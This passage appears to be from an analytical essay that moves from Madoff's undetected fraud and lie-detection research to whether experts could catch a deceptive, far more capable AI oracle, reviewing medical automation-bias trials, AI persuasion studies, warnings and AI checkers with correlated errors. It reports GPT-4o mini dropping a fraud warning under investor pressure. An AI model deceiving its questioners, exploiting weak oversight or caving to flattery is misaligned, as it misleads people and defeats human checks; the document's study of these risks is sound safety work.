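Some private firms avoided Madoff even though, unlike the SEC, they had no legal right to see his trade records. Markopolos's employer had asked him to work out how to copy Madoff's strategy. Markopolos wrote in *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme* that four hours of research in February 2000 proved mathematically that Madoff was a fraud. The four hours probably cover only the calculations, because in an early submission that the SEC later released, he described collecting scraps of information over three months.

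Markopolos said he had no inside knowledge, but he had almost 13 years in the business and had traded similar strategies, so he knew what Madoff's results should have looked like. He also wrote that he deserved any reward on offer and was tired of hearing Madoff's strategy praised as risk-free. Examiners might reasonably have been wary of those motives, but they could have checked his figures without trusting him.

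The French bank Société Générale sent a team to New York for a routine check in 2003. The team found that Madoff's numbers didn't add up, and the bank blacklisted his firm, according to a *New York Times* story quoted by the New York Personal Injury Attorney Blog.

Aksia, a firm that advises investors, looked into Madoff in 2007 because some of its clients had money with him. Its staff interviewed several of his former traders and learned that his firm's own trading was far too small to pay the returns he reported. A private investigator watched the office of Madoff's auditor for three weeks. The auditor of this multi-billion-dollar business had one active accountant and a 78-year-old partner living in Florida. The accountant hung up when Aksia called posing as a potential client. Madoff telephoned and talked for nearly an hour about backup electricity and trading in the 1980s, but Aksia's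 staff kept to their plan to ask for his accounts.

Even Aksia was not certain. In its August 2007 report, it gave four possible explanations, from an honest business to a fraud, and asked how a fraudster could have fooled so many people, "including presumably the NASD and SEC". Aksia treated the SEC's silence as evidence against fraud, but the SEC had never made the check that would have justified this.

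Other investors noticed the warning signs but misread them. McElhaney quotes Aksia as saying that a common theory was that Madoff was lying about his strategy but had some other way of making money. People who believed this had detected a lie but still had a reason to stay invested. HedgeNordic's *Big Madoff investor warned clients* reports that one of the largest investors in the scheme warned its own clients that Madoff's firm "could abscond with those assets", and they still put in $2.75 billion.

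The psychologist Stephen Greenspan had just published a book, *Annals of Gullibility*, when he discovered that he was one of the victims. He had lost a third of his retirement savings, according to Quartz's *The person who's best at lying to you is you*. In *Why We Keep Falling for Financial Scams* (2009), an essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, he used himself as a case study of how an expert on gullibility and financial scams could be deceived.

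Greenspan's case, like that of the finance columnist Charlotte Cowles, can't show how often such people are deceived. His expertise was in why people believe things, not in options trading. He had invested in the Rye Prime Bond Fund, which passed money to Madoff, so knowing how a persuader works would have helped only if he had thought to question Madoff, who was two steps removed from him.

### How well professionals detect lies

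The SEC's examiners relied heavily on judging whether Madoff's answers were plausible. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined psychological research on how well people can tell lies from truths just by watching or listening to a speaker. The 24,483 people tested, who had no special training or aids, were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to assume that others are honest.

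These figures give a d′ of only about 0.2, compared with about 1.05 for people who judged the Kenyan text messages without tips. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but text messages may contain a strange link or a request for a PIN, whereas a speaker's face and voice offer much less evidence. If an examiner with average ability hears 100 statements, 10 of them lies, the examiner will doubt about 5 of the lies and 35 of the true statements. About 12% of the doubted statements will then be lies, hardly more than the 10% among all the statements.

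In Bond and DePaulo's analysis, people with relevant jobs, such as police officers, psychiatrists and auditors, were almost exactly as accurate as non-experts at telling lies from truth (a difference of −0.02 standard deviations). A separate meta-analysis by Aamodt and Custer, published the same year, found an average accuracy of 54.2%. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students, and education, experience and confidence made no significant difference. A professional who feels sure that a speaker is honest is therefore no more likely to be right than one who is unsure.

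*Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a meta-analysis from 2011, found that the behaviour people associate with lying largely matches the behaviour that does accompany it (correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two analyses). This contradicts the explanation that people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as a shifty gaze. Lies are hard to detect because liars and honest people behave almost alike. The researchers concluded that making liars behave more differently, for example through the way an interviewer questions them, would help more than teaching people which signs to look for.

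This casts doubt on one of the SEC consultants' suggestions. They noted that Madoff became agitated, secretive and angry when examiners asked for certain documents, and thought examiners lacked training in reading such behaviour. But an honest manager might also be angry at being investigated. A manager's reluctance to hand over a document is more useful as a reason to get it from someone else than as a sign of dishonesty.

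Most of these studies gave people a short statement from a stranger and no chance to look anything up, so the low accuracy figures don't mean that professionals are bad at uncovering lies in their work. A detective or auditor with a week to check the facts has a much easier task. Blair, Levine and Shaw found in 2010 that even without an investigation, people judged statements more accurately when they had information about the context to compare them with.

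### Project Alpha

Scientists can have the same difficulty when they control an experiment less than they think. In 1979 James McDonnell, the chairman of an aircraft company, gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 for a laboratory to study psychic powers. The physicist Peter Phillips set up the laboratory, and two teenage magicians, Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, volunteered as psychics. They were working with James Randi, a magician known for exposing fake psychics. According to *The Project Alpha Papers*, the hoax was the two young magicians' idea. The experiments lasted more than 160 hours, according to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Project Alpha*.

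Randi had sent the laboratory a letter with cautions about how to prevent trickery. The researchers ignored at least one of them in their early, exploratory tests of spoon bending. He had advised using one object at a time, with a permanent mark, but *Project Alpha (hoax)* describes how the researchers put out many different spoons, each with a paper label on a loop of string. Anyone who swapped the labels on two spoons of slightly different shape could make one appear to have bent since the researchers measured it, without using any force.

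Phillips tightened the rules only after he heard rumours that the two were connected with Randi. Their results then declined sharply. The stricter tests apparently stopped most of the trickery that the laboratory's loose early ones had allowed. This happened before Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference in 1983, so the Skeptic's Dictionary's claim that the magicians fooled the scientists for four years is too simple.

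The decline is imperfect evidence that the stricter rules worked, because the rumours would also have made the staff watch more closely. But the researchers didn't need to know how to do the tricks to benefit from Randi's advice. If they had used one permanently marked spoon from the start, the label trick would have been impossible, whether or not anyone suspected it. Similarly, Madoff's examiners could have asked DTC for his holdings without understanding Markopolos's reasoning about options.

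### Failures are easier to find than successes

Madoff and Project Alpha are famous because the checks failed, so they don't show how often professional checkers are deceived. An examiner who stops a fraud in its first year may leave only an unread file, and a laboratory that turns away a fake psychic has nothing to publish. If checkers stopped 95 out of 100 frauds while they were still small, and the other five grew until they collapsed, someone who studied only the collapses would calculate a failure rate of 100% instead of 5%.

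A few counts of successes exist, such as the Japanese figure for frauds that bank staff and others prevented. But those people had an easier task in one way, because they were protecting someone else and hadn't spent hours listening to the caller themselves.

The firms that avoided Madoff are also a selected group, because journalists sought them out after his confession had proved their doubts right. Nobody collected the names of honest fund managers whom the same firms had turned away, so we can't tell how accurate their judgement was in general. An investor can decline on suspicion alone and lose only a possible profit, whereas the SEC needed enough evidence to bring a case.

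### Checking without relying on the suspect

The people who detected Madoff's fraud often saw the same warning signs as those who missed it, so comparing the two groups is still informative. Markopolos and the analysts at Renaissance worked out what Madoff's claims implied, such as how many options others must have sold him. Aksia checked whether his auditor could have audited the business. The SEC's staff kept asking Madoff for explanations, and he could invent a new one each time.

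The examiners also considered an outside check finished once they received an answer, even though Barclays and NASD both supplied information that should have prompted more questions. Writing down beforehand what each record should show would have made a blank record harder to ignore.

The consultants recommended that examiners verify a sample of trades or balances with an outside party whenever there is a specific allegation of fraud. The SEC's examination office accepted this and the other 36 recommendations. One team had not sent its letter to NASD because it thought the data would take too long to review, and using a sample deals with that objection. Someone still has to know that DTC exists and what its records cover. Several of the other recommendations called for more training and better-qualified teams, so the consultants didn't regard procedure as a substitute for expertise.

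Outside records also have gaps. On some days Madoff's paperwork showed Fairfield Sentry's entire portfolio in US Treasury bills, which a firm can hold through depositories in other countries. The SEC Office of Inspector General acknowledged that examiners trying to verify those bills might have needed help from institutions the SEC didn't supervise, and might not have reached a definite answer. The shares Madoff claimed to hold were much easier to check, because one American depository would have had a record of them.

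## Whether experts questioning a far more capable AI would be as vulnerable

Madoff deceived people who could have checked his claims with a central depository. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might one day know far more about a subject than the experts who question it, and they might have no depository to ask. A pessimistic argument from fraud research holds that expertise would do little to protect them:

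1. Knowledge and warnings protect people only weakly against human fraudsters.
2. The people who question an oracle would rely on their knowledge and on having been warned.
3. An AI far more capable than humans would persuade better than any fraudster.
4. So an oracle that tried to deceive its questioners would probably succeed, even if they were all experts.

The argument concerns an oracle that tries to deceive people. Fraud research can't show whether one would.

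### What fraud victims have in common with an oracle's questioners

Tests in which everyone faced the same approach best support the claim that knowledge and warnings protect people only weakly. In the Chicago test, which used a fake government agency, about half of the people without dementia who spoke to the caller went along with the call. Among known victims of mail fraud, a series of warning letters reduced repeat victimisation by only 22.4%.

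The well-informed victims in the NASD survey are weaker support, because fraudsters sought out people with money and some experience of investing. An oracle's questioners have all been in contact with it and have all responded, so two of the three factors in the formula for fraud are fixed:

P(deceived) = 1 × 1 × P(deceived given engagement)

Differences in exposure probably explain much of the victims' lead on the quiz, but they no longer matter once people are listening. The outcome then depends on how people judge what they hear, and at that stage the more financially literate people in Chicago were somewhat less likely to go along with the caller.

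But fixing those factors at 1 also removes a form of protection. Many people avoid fraud by not picking up the phone or by deleting a message unread. People questioning an oracle have to read its answers for it to be useful.

A financial literacy quiz is also a poor measure of expertise, and the Chicago caller lied mainly about which organisation was calling, not about finance. So the modest protection found in that test doesn't show whether a cardiologist would notice a false statement about a heart drug. Experiments that give professionals wrong advice about their own field are more relevant, and several have used AI as the adviser.

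### Doctors who received wrong advice from an AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

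Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the difference came entirely from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the difference on the flawed cases among those who did may have been closer to 40 points.

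That is a large effect on people who knew that AI makes mistakes. But the trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the other group received. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial also can't show whether the course was useful, because everyone had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse.

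Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how experience affects people's response to wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall, in points |
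|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The fall was about 40% smaller for very experienced radiologists than for inexperienced ones, but the very experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The AI's suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. Radiologists at work might therefore take more care, or they might take less because the AI is nearly always right.

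Other studies also find that experience helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students followed wrong suggestions most often, then the least experienced physicians.

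The most encouraging result for experts is harder to interpret because the experts and the public had different tasks. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. When the AI was wrong and a language model explained its answer, the public's accuracy fell by 21.1 percentage points. Wrong answers hardly affected the physicians. But the public chose between melanoma and a harmless mole, and was right 69.7% of the time without AI. The physicians had to name the disease themselves, and their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers to lose.

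Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task's difficulty. The proportion of "deferential" participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians. But the researchers counted people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, which would include a student who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the cases it got wrong. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how much the students knew about skin disease rather than how readily they gave in to the AI.

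A randomised trial of pathologists offers clearer reassurance. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in only 12 of those 120 (10%) did a pathologist do worse by adopting it. Pathologists may have deferred more often than that, since those who would have made the same mistake alone don't count as harmed. Even so, these specialists, who could examine the tissue themselves, seem to have rejected most of the wrong predictions that could have worsened their diagnoses.

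In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians who received a language model's explanations were also more likely to defer to the AI if they saw its diagnosis before making their own. The share who deferred was 19 percentage points higher than when they made their own diagnosis first. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his university department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence. If he is right, experts lose some of their advantage when they read the AI's answer before forming a view.

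### Answers an expert can and can't check

Experts can detect a false statement when it conflicts with something they know or can work out. An expert questioning an AI that knew the subject much better would often have no view of their own to compare its explanation with. The expert could then judge only whether the answer sounded right, and people who judge honesty from what a speaker says are right only slightly more often than chance.

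However, experts can sometimes check an answer that they couldn't have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. A persuasive answerer has no advantage, because the multiplication shows whether the answer is right. The same is true of a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, or a claim about a bank balance that the bank will confirm. Questioners who asked only for such answers wouldn't have to rely on their knowledge or their resistance to persuasion. This is the main weakness in the argument's second premise.

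Many valuable questions have answers that nobody can check quickly, such as whether a new drug will be safe over 20 years. Diagnosis may be similar. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the physicians couldn't tell when to accept GPT-4's advice because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He calls this a hypothesis because the trial didn't measure why the physicians failed to benefit.

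If that explanation is correct, experts questioning a more capable AI could believe it when it is wrong or dismiss it when it is right. Distrusting everything it said would protect them from deception, but they would get no benefit from using it.

The AI can provide sources for the expert to check, but this protects the expert less than it seems to. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions. After recording an answer, each physician saw an AI system's answer and the passages it had cited from a textbook and clinical guidelines. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. The invitation hadn't told them that some of the AI's answers would be wrong.

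Overall, the AI raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 31 times (64.6%).

| When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right | Cases | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No cited passage seemed to support the AI | 25 | 23 (92.0%) |
| At least one passage seemed to support it | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |

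The passages were real, but none could have shown that a wrong answer was correct. Some were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verified.

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive or unsupportive passages at random. Physicians may have seen supportive passages mainly when the wrong answer was already plausible, and they might have accepted it without any citation. But the result still counts against relying on evidence selected by whoever gave the answer. Madoff's examiners made a similar mistake when they accepted depository records from Madoff.

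The Pakistani trial also shows that access to independent sources isn't enough. The physicians could have looked up every case in conventional resources, though they had only about 12 minutes per case. An expert panel with more time, and a rule that someone must check each important claim, might do much better, but no trial described here tested such a rule.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

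The third premise is about systems that don't exist yet, but current AI already out-persuades skilled people in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

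The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat. AI moved it 4.6 points more, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours researching them and could earn bonuses for persuading people. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade participants in the first two experiments was reliably better than AI.

In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Persuading people to give away money is closer to fraud than changing their opinions, though people are likely to be more careful with their savings than with a £1 bonus.

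The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the debaters, who had by then been coached (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). An oracle's questioners might therefore partly protect themselves by requiring short answers and taking time over them. The result also makes it harder to predict what a far more capable AI could do. The systems in these experiments won by making more claims, which doesn't show that they found better arguments or understood their audience better than the debaters did.

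Knowing about the issue offered a little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile for this knowledge and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues examined 14 characteristics, and only this knowledge and people's initial opinion clearly affected the lead. But these figures compare AI with humans, so they don't show how far AI moved the better-informed people in total. The participants were also members of the public whose knowledge of a policy varied, not specialists in it.

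Participants could barely recognise false claims. When a larger share of a persuader's claims were inaccurate, participants were hardly more likely to feel that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Experts in the subject would presumably notice more, but the study didn't test them.

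Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Such fading would help an expert who has months to reconsider, but not one who acts on an answer immediately.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found an advantage for AI in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In their two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did, although some models were much more persuasive than others.

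The AI systems in these experiments argued for one side, whereas a deceptive oracle would presumably have to look like an honest source of information. Having to hide its aim might make it less persuasive, in which case the experiments would overstate the danger. For example, a chatbot that could argue only in passing, when a user happened to raise a topic, might have little effect.

However, people questioning an oracle would ask it directly about the subject that mattered, which would give it more opportunities to mislead them. They might also have no opinion of their own to defend, and it may be easier to give someone a false belief about an unfamiliar chemical than to change their politics.

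### Warnings about AI

If the questioners knew that the oracle might be trying to mislead them, they would have an advantage over most fraud victims. A short warning seems to reduce AI's influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested one on 3,208 Americans before they talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. This warning explained that people can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

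That figure may make the warning look more effective than it was. Without a warning, the chatbots moved people by an average of 8.4 points out of 100. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the warning's effect in points instead of percentages, they found that it reduced this shift by only 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The results probably differ because averaging percentages gives more weight to topics on which the chatbot had little effect even without a warning. By either method, much of the persuasion remained.

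In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no detectable difference, which is encouraging because an oracle's questioners might not know what it was trying to make them believe. The warning also didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI in general. But every chatbot in the study was trying to persuade, so the experiment can't show whether people who had read the warning would also resist accurate information. The tips in Kenya made people more suspicious of genuine messages as well as scams.

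Knowing only that the writer is an AI seems to make little difference. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that a plain label had little effect, but that showing people the chatbot's intent to persuade them, together with its exact instructions, reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues tested.

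This fits the view that people need to recognise persuasion as well as know the subject. It also shows a limit on how much warnings could help an oracle's questioners. The researchers could disclose the chatbot's instructions because they had written them, but developers who didn't know their system was deceptive could give only a general warning. After months of useful answers, the questioners might assume that the warning didn't concern them, as the Chinese fraud victims did with the warnings on their payment screens.

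### From these experiments to a far more capable AI

No experiment described here combined the conditions that the argument depends on: an AI that knows more than the experts and tries to deceive them about facts in their own field, and experts who expect this and have time to check. The medical trials tested experts, but not deliberate deception by an AI. The persuasion experiments tested deliberate persuasion of ordinary people, mostly on political opinions. Applying either set of results to an oracle is therefore an extrapolation.

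It isn't clear whether the medical trials understate the danger, because the AI's mistakes weren't chosen to deceive a particular physician, or overstate it, because the physicians had little time, expected the AI to be helpful and had no patient at risk. Extrapolating from current systems to a far more capable one is even more uncertain. Such an AI might convince almost anyone of almost anything, or its persuasiveness might be limited when the listener can look up the answer. Experiments on current AI can't show which is more likely.

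An oracle's position also differs from a fraudster's in a way that might help its questioners. Fraudsters can lose most of their targets and still make a living, because a person who sees through the lie usually just hangs up. An oracle would face the same questioners again and again. Suppose it gives 50 false answers and the experts have only a 5% chance of exposing each one, independently of the others. The chance that they expose at least one is:

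1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

After that, they could stop using the oracle or recheck everything it had told them. Even weak expertise could therefore be valuable against repeated deception. It would help little if a single false answer could do irreversible harm, because the experts would have a 95% chance of missing that answer. It would also help less if the experts had the same blind spots each time, because their chances of catching each false answer would not be independent.

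This weakens the argument's conclusion but doesn't refute it. The fraud studies and medical trials give good reason to doubt that experts would reliably catch a false answer just by reading it. They don't show that experts would usually be deceived if they could test the answers, compare them over time or refuse to act on claims they couldn't verify.

### Using a second AI as a check

Another possible safeguard is a different AI. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) found that AI models were better than people at warning investors about fraud. Powdthavee tested seven models on twelve written descriptions of investments, six of them fraudulent, in 3,360 conversations. For comparison, 1,201 American adults each acted as an adviser on one of the same investments.

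| Share who endorsed the investment | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, low risk | 78.3% | 44.1% |
| Legitimate, higher risk | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Fraudulent | 13–14% | 0% |

Most participants did well on a financial literacy test, with 77.5% scoring four or five on a five-point scale. About 60% of the less literate participants would have had to endorse a fraud to account for all the endorsements, so some of the financially literate participants probably endorsed one too. However, none of the participants took part as a trained financial adviser, so the study doesn't show that AI is better than professionals.

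The models were also much less willing to endorse legitimate investments, but caution doesn't seem to be the only reason they endorsed fewer frauds. The human advisers score about 1.9 on d′, which measures the ability to tell frauds from legitimate investments. The models would score about 2.7 even if they endorsed as many as 0.2% of frauds. However, the models saw the same six frauds repeatedly, and Powdthavee had based these on types that regulators already describe, whereas real frauds are often less obvious.

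The researcher then tested whether an enthusiastic investor could talk the adviser out of a warning. Between 16% and 26% of the people who had warned about a fraud said they dropped the warning under pressure, compared with 0% to 8% for the AI models. The gap was smaller when an AI judge coded what people had written. Under pressure, Claude and Gemini gave slightly stronger warnings, while GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.3 points on a five-point scale. In one conversation, GPT-4o mini replaced its warning with a checklist for going ahead with the investment.

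These results support using AI as a second opinion on ordinary investment offers, including for people who know something about finance. A human fraudster has no control over the victim's chatbot, and the chatbot hasn't spent hours on the phone becoming attached to the deal. But an AI that checks an oracle would be in a different position:

P(false answer gets through) = P(expert misses it) × P(checker misses it, given that the expert did)

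Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expert misses half of the false answers. If the checker misses 10% and their mistakes are unrelated, 5% of the false answers get through. If the checker instead misses 80% of the answers that the expert misses, 40% get through, only slightly fewer than the 50% that would get through without the checker.

There are reasons to expect a checker's mistakes to be related to the expert's or the oracle's. A checker much less capable than the oracle may be unable to verify the same answers the expert can't. An equally capable one may have similar training and faults to the oracle, and its questioners would need grounds for trusting it that they lack for the oracle. Powdthavee's experiment doesn't test this, because the models judged descriptions of frauds that were simpler than what they already knew about finance.

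If the AI checker had to support each objection with something the expert could examine directly, such as a calculation or an outside record, the expert could confirm the objection without trusting the checker. But if the checker raised no objection, the expert would still have to decide whether that meant the answer was true.
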